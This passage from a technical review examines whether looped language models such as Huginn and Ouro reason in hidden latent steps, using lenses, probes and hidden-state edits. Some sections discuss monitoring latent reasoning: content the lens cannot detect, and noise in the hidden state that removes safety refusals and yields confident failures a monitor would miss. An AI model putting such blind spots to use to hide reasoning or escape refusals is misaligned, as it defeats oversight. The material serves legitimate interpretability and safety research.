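Lu and colleagues write that the final answer consistently ranked ahead of the intermediate result, but also that the two swapped places around the sixth recurrence in most examples. These statements cannot both be true of the same curves. The first might describe the averages and the second individual questions, although a swap at about the same recurrence in most questions should also be visible in the average. The direction of the swap also matters, because in a serial calculation the intermediate result should lead at first and the final answer should then overtake it. Lu and colleagues speculate that the model may re-evaluate its answer in light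 of the intermediate result, and leave the question to later work.

### How the test could have missed a calculation

The experiment used only 67 questions, all of them easy. Huginn may have memorized the answers to many sums this small, in which case it had no intermediate steps to compute. It also failed on 81% of the full set, so the experiment may be better evidence of how Huginn handles a skill it mostly lacks than of how it handles tasks it has mastered.

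The word "the", which Lu and colleagues compared with the two digits, was also too weak a comparison. The four worked examples all had single-digit answers, so Huginn could learn that a digit should come next and raise every digit together. The early rise of 6 therefore does not establish that Huginn calculated 6, or that it did so at the same time as 7. A digit that was neither an operand nor a result would have been a better comparison.

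Both steps may also fit inside a single recurrence. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, trained small six-layer transformers to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table and add a third number. The models computed the first result and used it without writing it down. Huginn's state has also passed through six layers by the end of its first recurrence, two in the prelude and four in the block. Merin's results show that two steps can fit into six layers, but the models learned only this one task, so Huginn may not do the same. If it does, measurements taken once per recurrence would show both results appearing at the same time. An early result may also stay in the state for a long time. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which uses a different lens, reports that concepts Huginn computes by the second or third recurrence remain readable through all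 sixteen.

Lu and colleagues may also have applied the lenses to the wrong token, since they read only the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. In a question such as "What is (5 + 1) + 1?", the model could already compute 6 at the closing bracket, and attention could carry it to later tokens. Merin found this arrangement in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, on questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its country. Replacing the state at the city's name with the state for a city in another country changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of cases. At the last token of the prompt, the country could be read with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there had no effect up to layer 20 because the model had used the country earlier, at a different token.

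Finally, Huginn might store an intermediate result in a form that the lenses do not decode. Suppose a state has three coordinates, and the columns of $W_U$ for the tokens 6 and 7 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The model could store the value 6 in the third coordinate, where a later layer could use it, without raising either token's score. In a real model, most directions affect many tokens a little, so storing the value this way would probably shift many scores slightly without moving 6 to the top. Conversely, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out, a token that the logit lens does recover may play no part in the later computation.

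Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a latent chain of thought might be too subtle or too widely distributed for their tools to detect. Their experiment counts against one version of the idea, in which Huginn spreads the steps of a small sum over several recurrences and represents each result as an output token at the end of the prompt.

### A digit that is present but hard to read

Merin tested how much a failed probe proves by looking for something that must be available to the model, a digit copied from the question. The test covered two sizes of Ouro and two ordinary Qwen models. Merin built 137 sets of ten versions from 77 word problems, changing only the last digit of one number within each set. Any difference between the states at the last token of the prompt within a set must therefore come from that digit.

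An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time and has to work on unfamiliar kinds of question, identified the digit in only 12 to 27% of cases, where guessing gives 10%. Merin then subtracted the average state of the ten versions in each set, which removes what they share. A probe trained on the remaining differences identified the digit in 92 to 97% of cases in the smaller Ouro. The original states therefore contained the digit, but its effect on them was tiny compared with the differences between questions. More training data narrowed the gap, but even with about 45,000 training questions, the best single-prompt probe reached only 52%, in an ordinary Qwen model.

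This weakens many negative probing results, but it has limited bearing on Huginn's sums, because the lenses are not trained probes and Merin did not test Huginn. On bare additions, in which only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe read both operands almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues' questions are nearly as uniform, so a probe trained to find the intermediate result would be a sensible next test.

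Such a probe could still mislead, because if the state contains copies of 2 and 3, a classifier may compute their product, 6, even though the model never did. Merin therefore tested for an intermediate result in Ouro with pairs of word problems that differed in a single operation, so that the answer was $a + b - c$ in one version and $a - b - c$ in the other. Merin first removed everything in the states that copies of the three numbers, or the answer, could explain. If the model had computed the intermediate result, what remained should vary with $a + b$ in the first version and $a - b$ in the second.

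The states carried only a faint trace of the running total. Shortly before the last digit of the answer, $a + b$ explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in the first version, against 0.4% for $a - b$. In the second version, $a - b$ explained 0.8% and $a + b$ explained 0.1%. Unrelated combinations of the numbers explained about 0.1%. Because $a + b$ equals the answer plus $c$, a model that found the answer in some other way and then combined it with $c$ could also produce this pattern. Merin found no clear sign of a running total before the model had read $c$, and could not establish that the model uses the trace.

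### What probes find in Huginn

Researchers have trained probes on Huginn to detect other kinds of information, with more success. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues used ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each question with each of its possible answers, ran each pair through the model, and averaged the states of all the pair's tokens after every layer. They then trained a linear probe on these averages to pick the correct pair. On new questions, the probe's accuracy rose steeply over Huginn's first ten or so recurrences and then levelled off.

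That is also roughly when Huginn's top token becomes final for most tokens and its accuracy at predicting text stops improving, so these recurrences are useful. But the probe can't show whether they refine an answer or carry out a chain of steps. It measures the same thing at every depth, whether an answer fits its question, and this should become clearer over time if the model is refining its answer. With a chain of steps, different pieces of information would have to become readable one after another. The smooth rise does not rule out a chain, because it is an average over questions. If each question became clear suddenly, but at a different recurrence, the average would still rise gradually.

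Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, does report sudden changes. The study borrows from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information abruptly becomes available to the whole brain. Rahbar trained probes to recover grammatical and other linguistic labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or what kind of named entity it mainly mentions. To measure how suddenly a probe's accuracy rises with recurrence $i$, Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve:

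$$f(i) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta (i - i_0)}}$$

Here $i_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $\beta$ is its steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes $4.39/\beta$ steps. For Huginn, $\beta$ averaged 234.8 over the recurrences, compared with 111.0 when Rahbar measured along the layers.

Taken literally, a steepness $\beta$ of 234.8 means that the rise takes about 0.02 recurrences, or 0.6 of a recurrence if the scale runs from 0 to 1 over 32 recurrences. Accuracy was measured only once per recurrence, so the measurements can establish only that it jumped between two neighbouring points. Many values of $\beta$ would fit such a jump almost equally well, so the ratio between 234.8 and 111.0 means little. The fitting procedure also capped $\beta$ at 300, and the fitted value for one grammar task was 299.9.

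Rahbar's checks were weaker for Huginn than for the other models. The shuffled-label control, which tests whether the probes produce steep curves from meaningless data, did not include Huginn because the run exceeded its time limit. Rahbar had predicted that Huginn would have steeper transitions than ordinary transformers, and measured across the recurrences after the measurement across the layers contradicted this. The data did not confirm three of the study's four advance predictions as stated. Even if the jumps are real, each is a single change in one label about the wording of a sentence, which a model may well settle in one pass, so they do not show a series of reasoning steps.

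### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) ran Huginn from many random starting states on SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. In three-dimensional PCA plots, the trajectories that led to a correct answer to a problem lay close together, while those that led to an incorrect answer were more scattered.

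They then trained classifiers to predict correctness from the first step, the first two, and so on up to all 32. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random correct example higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers reached almost 1.0 on SVAMP and about 0.8 on MBPP. Performance improved with more steps, then levelled off.

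Du and colleagues suggest that the large early movements may reflect exploration, perhaps including search or backtracking, that the smoother middle section is refinement, and that the final convergence marks a conclusion. But the same three phases would appear without any exploration if the state started from random noise and covered a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each recurrence, because it would move a lot at first and very little at the end.

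The classifiers do not provide evidence of steps either, because the label describes only the final answer. A trajectory counts as correct whether Huginn guessed the answer at once or carried out a long calculation. The classifiers may also succeed largely by recognising which problems Huginn can solve. Du and colleagues used the classifier to choose among sampled trajectories. A nearly perfect classifier should find a correct answer whenever the sample contains one, yet on SVAMP the selection raised Huginn's accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.8%. The most likely reason is that the samples for most problems were either all right or all wrong, so the classifier could score highly by separating easy problems from hard ones.

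On GSM8K, selection raised accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%. Lu and colleagues measured less than 5% on the same benchmark when written reasoning was suppressed, so Huginn was probably writing out its working in the selection tests. The classifier received the states for every token of the output, so it could pick up mistakes that were already visible in the text. Written working would also explain why trajectories from different starting states ended in different places, although the starting state usually has little effect on where Huginn's states end up. A small early difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and from then on the model is processing a different text.

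The method also works without looping. Du and colleagues applied it to ordinary transformers by treating their successive layers as the trajectory, and some of the gains were much larger. For example, Llama-2-7B rose from 47.3% to 77.6% on SVAMP.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested some of these alternative explanations on a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro. A probe read the model's states over the first 48 tokens of its written reasoning about logic puzzles, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with a ROC-AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a further 1,164 questions, however, confidence and simple features of the question together predicted correctness about as well as the states did.

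Question difficulty only partly explained the probe's results. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe gave the right one the higher score 74% of the time. But a separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same text did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the signal. The tests did not show that Ouro itself uses the signal.

Kirin also tracked a related signal across loops with a probe that ranked finished answers by quality. At an early layer, the probe picked the best answer 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, against 28% by chance. A probe trained on the fourth loop worked about as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop. The loops therefore seem to strengthen the same signal, which is faintly present from the start, as would be expected from refinement. But a probe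 for quality would not detect other changes in the state between loops.

### Whether recurrences do different jobs

If Huginn reasoned in steps, one recurrence might specialise in gathering the numbers and another in combining them. Ordinary transformers do divide their work by depth. Broadly, the early layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers hold the representations most useful for classifying a text, and the late layers prepare the prediction. Researchers call these phases stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues looked for them in looped models, using among other things a mixing score:

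$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{H(a_i)}{\log i}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $a_i$ is the set of attention weights that token $i$ gives to itself and the tokens before it, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly those weights are spread. The score is 0 if each token attends to only one token and 1 if each token attends equally to all the tokens available to it.

The stages repeated in every pass through the recurrent block, so at this level of description the work is divided between layers rather than between recurrences. In Ouro, each loop had a mixing profile like that of a whole Llama model. In the retrofitted models, the prelude and coda kept the first and last stages of the original transformer, while the loop cycled through the middle ones. Parcae's profile resembled that of a version trained with only one recurrence. Huginn's profile did not match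 that of any known ordinary transformer, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to the way it normalises its states after every layer, but its layers also settled into constant behaviour.

That does not exclude a serial calculation. A person adding up a column of figures performs the same operation on every line, with a different number each time, and a loop could do the same. The mixing score would not change if a layer put 90% of its attention on one number in the third recurrence and 90% on another in the fourth, with the rest spread in the same way. Such shifts become less possible as the states settle, because the attention patterns then have to settle too.

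Attention heads in the same layer play different roles, and a head could also switch roles between recurrences. Researchers have found such switching in looped models that process images. To test for it in language models, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec et al.) uses eight statistics to summarise where each head attends. It then divides the change in a head's statistics across recurrences by the typical difference between two heads. A ratio near 0 means that the head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means that it changes as much as if it had become a different head.

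The ratio ranged from 0.02 in the retrofitted OLMo-2 to 0.44 in the smaller Ouro, and the heads in all eight models remained recognisable. All the heads shared a drift that made up about half of the movement and closely followed the size of the changes in the state. Removing this drift lowered the smaller Ouro's ratio to 0.24. In Ouro and LoopUS, the remaining movement was almost the same for every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each iteration, not a response to the problem. Olszowiec and colleagues examined only the last layer of each recurrent block, which leaves out three of the four layers in Huginn's block.

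A head with a stable role can still retrieve different information in later iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models prompts that stated the answer to a question before asking it, and measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to that answer. In the first iteration, no model gave the answer more attention than it would have received if attention were spread evenly. The smaller Ouro then increased its attention to the answer sixteenfold within two iterations, to about twice the even level, and Huginn reached the same level more gradually. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 stayed at the even level throughout. The models only had to find and copy a stated answer, so the task did not test whether they can combine what they find into a new result.

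## Interventions on the hidden states

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the hidden state during a run and see how the output changes. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Japan. If replacing the representation of Japan in its hidden state with one of Italy changes the answer from Tokyo to Rome, the model was using that representation. If the answer stays the same, the representation may have been a by-product, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer.

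### Readable patterns that do not affect the answer

Coconut and CODI are language models that feed a hidden state back into the network in place of a written word, which lets them add reasoning steps without producing text. Researchers have interpreted their states in much the same way as Huginn's, although neither model repeats a block in depth. In Coconut, probability shifted step by step towards the graph nodes that lead to the target, which seemed to show a search through the graph. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model on the same curriculum, with learned tokens in place of the fed-back states. The control produced the same pattern, so it does not depend on the feedback.

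Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps altogether. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task, where the apparent search had shown up.

Kirin found a similar gap in Ouro and could not use the probe signals about correctness to improve answers. Pushing the states along directions taken from probes did not help, and neither did giving extra loops to questions that the probe classified as hard. These results apply only to the methods and intervention strengths that Kirin tried.

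Activation patching, the least selective intervention, replaces a whole hidden state with one recorded on another prompt. *Beyond the Training Horizon* warns that this can transfer several properties at once, such as a word's meaning and how far the calculation has progressed. A narrower edit changes only the part of the state that represents one concept, but the researcher first has to find that part.

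### How the Jacobian lens works

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, made such edits in Huginn and the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, with the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B for comparison. They adapted a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed for ordinary transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method starts by estimating how a small change to one state changes a later state, on average over many texts.

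The answer is a matrix of average derivatives, called a mean Jacobian:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Here $h_v$ is the state after layer $v$, and $h_t$ is the state at a later target layer $t$. Like Lu and colleagues, Wang and Reid treated Huginn's 16 recurrences as one long stack of layers. They averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each.

To read a state, they multiplied it by $J_v$ and applied the prediction head to the result. The logit lens skips the multiplication, so it assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same format as the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of format. Gurnee and colleagues explain that averaging the derivatives also matters, because those from a single prompt mix the model's general tendency to say a word with what it is doing with that word in that prompt.

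The same matrix also shows where to make an edit. If $w_u$ is the column of the prediction matrix $W_U$ for token $u$, the direction

$$d_u = \frac{J_v^\top w_u}{\lVert J_v^\top w_u \rVert}$$

is the one along which a small nudge raises that token's score the most, on average. Wang and Reid could add a concept by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d_u$, or remove it by replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d_u)\,d_u$. They could also swap two concepts by moving the strength of one onto the direction of the other. If Japan were the first coordinate of a three-number state and Italy the second, removing Japan would turn (3, 0, 5) into (0, 0, 5), and swapping Japan for Italy would turn it into (0, 3, 5). The third coordinate stays the same in both cases.

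### Why the lens reaches only about two recurrences

The lens can also understate effects because it averages over prompts. If a nudge raises a coordinate of the later state by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the state on every prompt. In all three models, a nudge's effects are similar across prompts over short distances but differ over long ones, so the average shrinks as the later state gets further from the nudged one.

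In Huginn, the average effect of nudging a state in the middle of the loop falls below 6% of the nudge's size within four or five recurrences. Simple fading probably explains only a small part of this. At the rate Dau and colleagues measured, a factor of 0.892 per recurrence, random noise would keep more than half its size after five recurrences. Most of the loss must then come from responses that differ between prompts and cancel out in the average.

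As a result, a Huginn lens gives sensible readings only in the one or two recurrences before its target. Wang and Reid therefore fitted lenses with targets at recurrences 4, 8 and 12 and at the final output, and later added one for the end of every recurrence. Lenses at the same distance from their targets were almost identical. The lenses for recurrences 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when Wang and Reid misaligned them by one recurrence. On average, Huginn's block has the same effect at recurrence 12 as at recurrence 8, but the average could hide differences on individual prompts.

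Other effects on the state reach only a short distance, but the encoded prompt's average effect does not shrink with distance, because the model feeds the encoded prompt into the block again at every recurrence.

### Tokyo appears early, Italy hardly at all

One of the test prompts was "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". With the lens aimed at recurrence 4, Tokyo was the top token at recurrences 2 and 3. With the later lenses, it was the top token at recurrences 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15. No single lens covers the whole loop, but together they indicate that Huginn reaches the answer by the second or third recurrence and that the answer stays readable until the end.

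This reading is much clearer than the one the logit lens gave for Huginn's arithmetic, and it leaves little for the later recurrences to add to this answer. It does not show whether Huginn gets from sushi to Japan and then from Japan to Tokyo, as a person would, because Wang and Reid report timings only for Tokyo. The state has passed through 14 layers by the end of the third recurrence, which may well be enough for both steps.

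Huginn did worse on riddles about a country shaped like a boot. With a prompt for that country's currency, the answer became readable only late and weakly. Asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered with the euro instead of the lira.

To see which concepts were present, Wang and Reid rebuilt each state from a small number of lens directions and counted how often each word was among the first 25 with a substantial weight. Italy, Italian and the words for the lira together appeared only 5 times across all the layers and tokens. By contrast, in Ouro, which answered correctly, the count for "euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop and then fell to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose steadily from 177 to 390.

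In this example, the model that identified the country answered correctly, while the other followed the obvious association between 2002 and the euro. This is what one would expect if a correct answer required identifying Italy first. However, the example compares only two models on one riddle, without changing either model's states.

With only four lenses, the same counts also rose as the loop went on, which made Huginn seem to accumulate concepts. They rose because the later states happened to lie closer to a target, and the trend disappeared with a lens for every recurrence. On a question about what the largest land animal eats, the count stayed between 31 and 44 in each of eleven recurrences. This gives no sign of a growing list of intermediate results, although a model could also keep the count constant by replacing each result with the next.

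### Changing the prompt inside the loop

Tokyo could remain readable because Huginn stores the answer in its latent state once it has found it, or because it recomputes the answer from the encoded prompt at every recurrence. Wang and Reid distinguished between these possibilities by changing the injected encoding $e$ partway through the loop while leaving the state alone. If the answer is stored, it should still be readable after the change.

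One experiment weakened the encoding. Multiplying it by 0.75 made almost no difference, but multiplying it by 0.25 or less changed the predicted next token on all eight test prompts, even when only the last four of the 16 recurrences received the weakened version. Another experiment removed the encoding completely from recurrence 8 onward. The answer's median rank in the vocabulary was 11 up to recurrence 7, dropped to 2,749 at recurrence 8, and then dropped to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

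The results of removing the prompt's encoding are weaker evidence than they appear. Huginn's block always received an encoded prompt during training, so running without one might disrupt its computation and destroy even an answer that the state had already stored.

The other experiment avoids this problem because the block always receives a normal encoding. Wang and Reid took three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and replaced one prompt's encoding with the other's during the run. They tested both directions and several starting points, for 30 configurations in all. The output changed to the new prompt's answer every time, even when the replacement came at recurrence 12, with only four recurrences left. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

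Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continually recomputes its answer from the injected prompt, and that its state has a memory of only about two recurrences. The swap rules out the possibility that Huginn settles on an answer early and keeps it for the rest of the loop. But the word "recomputes" may suggest more than the experiment shows. The toy loop $s_i = s_{i-1}/2 + e$ settles at 6 when $e = 3$. If $e$ then changes to 5, the state moves to 8, 9, 9.5 and 9.75 on its way to 10. It moves from its old answer to nearly its new one within four recurrences, without any reasoning. Any loop that re-reads the prompt at each recurrence and converges to a fixed point set by the prompt should behave this way.

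The swap limits how a latent chain of thought could work. Huginn's state would not reliably hold a result from recurrence 3 until recurrence 12 unless something kept renewing it. A chain in which each recurrence uses the result of the previous one is still possible, because it would need only a short memory. For these questions, the chain would also have to be short or reuse most of the old state, since four recurrences were enough to produce the new answer.

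### Redirecting and adding concepts

Wang and Reid next edited the concepts themselves, using several tests from the original study of ordinary transformers. In the verbal report test, they took a concept the model had already computed and was about to name, and swapped it for another. The swap counts as a success if the new concept is among the five most likely next tokens. In the introspection test, they added a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked the model what it was thinking of.

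The two remaining tests check whether the model uses an edited concept. Each test swaps an intermediate concept that a prompt's answer depends on, then checks whether the answer changes to the one the new concept implies. One test uses questions with two linked steps. The other, called flexible generalisation, covers countries, months, animals and numbers. The baselines in the table are the models' scores on the same tasks without any edit.

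| Test | Huginn | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a concept about to be named | 98% | 80% | 69% |
| Naming an unrelated added concept | 0 of 97 in the top 100 | 31% as top token | None in the top 100 |
| Two-step swap (baseline) | 6% (28%) | 29% (48%) | 52% (63%) |
| Flexible generalisation (baseline) | 13% (44%) | 38% (66%) | 42% (not reported) |

The 98% result for Huginn shows that the lens directions control which word the model outputs. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the edit comes shortly before the output and replaces a word that the model was already about to produce.

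The low scores on the last two tests are hard to interpret without the baselines. Huginn solves only 28% of the two-step questions without edits, so an edit has few chances to work. The edited score is about a fifth of the baseline for Huginn, three-fifths for Ouro and four-fifths for Qwen. This comparison is rough because the model also has to know the answer for the new concept, but it suggests that Huginn's low score is due partly to weak ability and partly to the edits working less well than in the other models.

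Doubling the strength of the edits reduced Huginn's successes on flexible generalisation from 25 of 192 to 2. At normal strength, 12 of the successes were for countries, 10 for months, 3 for animals and none for numbers, with 48 attempts in each category. The lens therefore provides no evidence that Huginn's answers depend on numbers in its latent states, the question that started the debate about arithmetic.

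The 25 successes are still the closest thing to direct evidence that Huginn uses one piece of latent content to produce another. However, Wang and Reid applied each swap at every token of the prompt, which may have much the same effect as changing a word in the question. Testing for a hidden chain requires changing a result that the model itself computed.

Adding a concept to the hidden state from outside failed in Huginn. The strongest additions improved the median rank of the added concept from 40,666 to 16,258, so they affected the state, but no concept came near the top. For "lightning", increasing the strength of the addition took the word from rank 7,524 to rank 8 in Ouro, while in Huginn its rank stopped improving at around 3,000.

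Wang and Reid link this difference to training, because only Ouro was trained with the prediction head applied after every loop, which required states that the head could turn into words. The explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

### Removing concepts, and how Ouro rebuilds them

In the removal tests, Wang and Reid used only questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how many answers stayed correct. They removed either a single concept or the ten lens directions that best reconstructed each state. They edited Huginn's states just before recurrences 8 and 12 and before the final output, and Ouro's states in loops 2 to 4. "Early only" in the table means just before recurrence 12 in Huginn and in loop 2 in Ouro.

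| What they removed | Answers kept by Huginn | Answers kept by Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 28 of 28 | 42 of 42 |
| The concept the question depends on | 17 of 28 | 30 of 42 |
| The same concept, early only | 28 of 28 | 42 of 42 |
| The answer word | 0 of 28 | 8 of 42 |
| Ten best directions | 1 of 28 | 0 of 42 |
| Ten best directions, early only | 27 of 28 | 6 of 42 |
| Ten random words | 26 of 28 | 37 of 42 |

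The controls show that the damage comes from what Wang and Reid removed, not from removal in general. The row for the concept that the question depends on is the most informative about reasoning. Removing that concept changed 11 of Huginn's 28 answers, so Huginn was using it in at least some cases. Removing the answer word is less informative, because it may only stop the model from outputting a word it has already selected.

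Huginn recovered from nearly every early removal, even when Wang and Reid removed ten directions at once. This fits the swap experiment, since Huginn receives the prompt again at every recurrence and needs only a few recurrences to restore what is missing. Late removals caused all the damage. When Wang and Reid removed the question's concept only in the last window, Huginn kept 17 of 28 answers, the same number as when they removed it in all three windows.

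Ouro never re-reads the prompt, but it also recovered completely from losing a single concept in loop 2. Wang and Reid argue that each loop turns its conclusions into a form the prediction head can read, and the next loop rebuilds the concepts from there. In the boot riddle, for example, the lens found Italy in both loops 2 and 3, but a Jacobian spanning the boundary between them did not carry it across. Ouro can only rebuild from what is left in its states, which probably explains why it kept 6 of 42 answers after losing ten directions.

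The flexible generalisation test shows later loops rebuilding the original answer after an edit. Editing loops 2, 3 and 4 together changed the answer in 38% of cases, while editing loop 2 alone did so in 21%. When editing loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, but it fell to 44 by the end of loop 4 and the original answer returned to the top. Editing only loop 4 worked in 25% of cases. It failed in the rest because the original answer was already firmly in first place, and the edit raised the new one only to rank 11.

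Steering Ouro and Huginn through their hidden states would therefore require different approaches. In Ouro, an edit has to continue through every remaining loop, while in Huginn it has to come in the last recurrence or two. If an edit in the middle of Huginn's loop has no effect, that is weak evidence that the edited content was unimportant, because the model may have restored it.

### Random noise at the start of the loop

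Olszowiec and colleagues, in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, made a much cruder change by adding random noise to the loop's starting state, scaled to that state's length. They then compared the written answers with those from a run without added noise.

The noise had almost no effect on the re-read loops. With noise 50 times as long as the starting state, 63% of Huginn's answers to a set of mostly harmful or provocative requests were fluent and on topic, the same share as without noise. The wording did change, probably because the noise affected which word was chosen when candidates were almost equally likely. The noisy answers scored 0.63 for similarity to the clean ones, on a scale where 1 means identical text.

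The carry loops withstood noise vectors as long as the starting state, but broke down at higher levels. At four times that length, the share of fluent, on-topic answers fell from 75% to 1% in the smaller Ouro and from 79% to 0% in the larger one. Some outputs were garbled. Others were fluent text about mathematics or programming unrelated to the request, which Olszowiec and colleagues call prompt amnesia. Ouro was more confident than usual in these answers, so a monitor that flags low confidence would miss the failure.

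Noise in the initial state leaves the encoded prompt intact in Huginn but damages the only copy in Ouro, which makes the contrast less surprising. The test confirms that a loop that receives the prompt again at each step does not depend on its initial state, but it does not compare how well the two designs would work with a damaged prompt.

Olszowiec and colleagues say in one place that the noise affects only the last token of the prompt and in another that it affects every token. The second description better fits Ouro's loss of the whole prompt, because if only the last token were damaged, the model could still attend to the others.

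Olszowiec and colleagues also compared the hidden states of noisy and clean runs. In Huginn, the difference between them first grew by 8 to 10% and ended at 93 to 97% of its initial size, which is much less recovery than Dau and colleagues found. The two measurements are not equivalent, because Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over all the words of the answers. Once two answers diverge, their states represent different texts, and there is no reason to expect them to converge.

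Noise twice the length of the starting state weakened the smaller Ouro model's safety training but did not yet destroy its language. The model refused about a quarter of the harmful test requests, down from 73%. Olszowiec and colleagues read 73 answers in which a refusal had disappeared and found that only 12 complied with the request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began reasoning about it but never reached an answer.

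### Content the lens cannot detect

The Jacobian lens finds content through its effect on a target state, so it can barely detect content that is not currently helping to determine the next token. Wang and Reid call this a structural blind spot. When they asked three models to bring an absent concept to mind, the lens found no trace of it in any of them. The lens cannot show whether the models did not follow the request or represented the concept without using it.

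This matters for the search for a latent chain of thought because a model might store a partial result during a long calculation and use it later, and the lens could easily miss the result until then. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and 50 of its directions account for just 10% of the variation in Huginn's states.

The finding that Huginn's memory lasts about two recurrences depends partly on the lens, which Wang and Reid used to track the ranks of the old and new answers. The output followed the new prompt in all 30 swaps, and that result does not depend on the lens. However, the state may still have held traces of the old prompt that did not affect the answer.

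### Orbits and chains of results

None of these experiments altered an orbit, so the purposes that Geiping and colleagues suggested for Huginn's orbits remain untested. Wang and Reid edited directions that represent words, which need not lie in the plane of an orbit. Adding noise at the start does not test the orbit either, because the state may return to it. A direct test would hold the state at the centre of its circle, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the effect on the answer with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Park and Rusch's work on puzzle models is a reason to repeat this test at several points in the loop, since an oscillation can be useful early and unnecessary later.

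It is also unknown whether Huginn uses one latent result to compute the next. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, ran the kind of test that would answer this on a small looped model with six recurrences. The model had learned made-up facts that link one entity to another, and each question named a starting entity and a chain of ten links to follow. Partway through a run, Massoli and colleagues replaced the current entity with one from a different chain by editing only the part of a single token's state that a probe used to tell entities apart.

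For edits at recurrences 2 to 4, the next two entities in the chain changed to match the new entity in 81 to 98% of cases after one more recurrence. For edits at recurrences 2 to 5, the final answer was the one the new entity implied in 79 to 97% of cases, far more often than after equally large random edits. Inserting the same entity from a run that had reached it by a different route left the original answer unchanged more than 99% of the time. The model was therefore using the entity's identity rather than some other property carried over by the edit.

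Massoli and colleagues caution that results from synthetic tasks may not extend to models trained on natural text. The equivalent experiment on Huginn would change the intermediate result of 2 × 3 + 1 in the hidden state from 6 to 5 and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 6. This requires problems that Huginn can solve reliably without writing out its working, which may be hard to find given its low scores on three-number sums and two-step questions.

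## What extra iterations do for task performance

Repeating the recurrent block makes Huginn much better at school mathematics when it can write out its working, but barely better when it must answer immediately. This may be because extra iterations improve each written step but don't remove the need to write the steps out.

### Mathematics with and without written working

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt and let it reason in text. It solved no problems with one recurrence. With 32 recurrences, it solved 34.80% under strict scoring, which accepts answers only in the expected format, and 42.08% under flexible scoring, which also accepts other formats.

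Lu and colleagues also used eight examples, but suppressed written reasoning, as they had in their lens experiments. The table compares their results with those of Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), who allowed written reasoning when they ran Huginn on the same benchmark in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*.

| Recurrences | Written working allowed (Jin and colleagues) | Final answer only (Lu and colleagues) |
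|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 3.11% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 4.47% |
| 16 | 38.2% | 4.78% |
| 32 | 39.1% | 4.93% |
| 64 | 39.7% | 4.70% |
| 128 | – | 4.93% |
| 256 | – | 4.62% |

The test set has 1,319 questions, so the rise from 3.11% to 4.93% is an increase from 41 correct answers to 65. From 8 recurrences on, the number of correct answers stays between 59 and 65. Merin repeated the answer-only test at 32 recurrences and got 5.5%.

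For comparison, Lu and colleagues give scores of 24.87% (strict) and 38.13% (flexible) with written reasoning. They list these scores under 64 recurrences, but the scores match those that Geiping and colleagues report for 32 recurrences with a system prompt and no worked examples. The higher pair, 34.80% and 42.08%, comes from a prompt that presents eight worked examples as earlier turns of a chat. Changing the prompt therefore moves Huginn's strict score by about ten points, far too little to explain a drop to 5%.

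Extra recurrences can help much more when a model writes out its steps than when it has to answer at once, because improvements in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose a solution requires eight correct steps. If extra recurrences raise the reliability of each step from 70% to 88%, the share of fully correct solutions rises from 6% to 36%. A model that has to answer at once doesn't get this benefit, because it has to complete all eight steps while processing the prompt and the first token of the answer.

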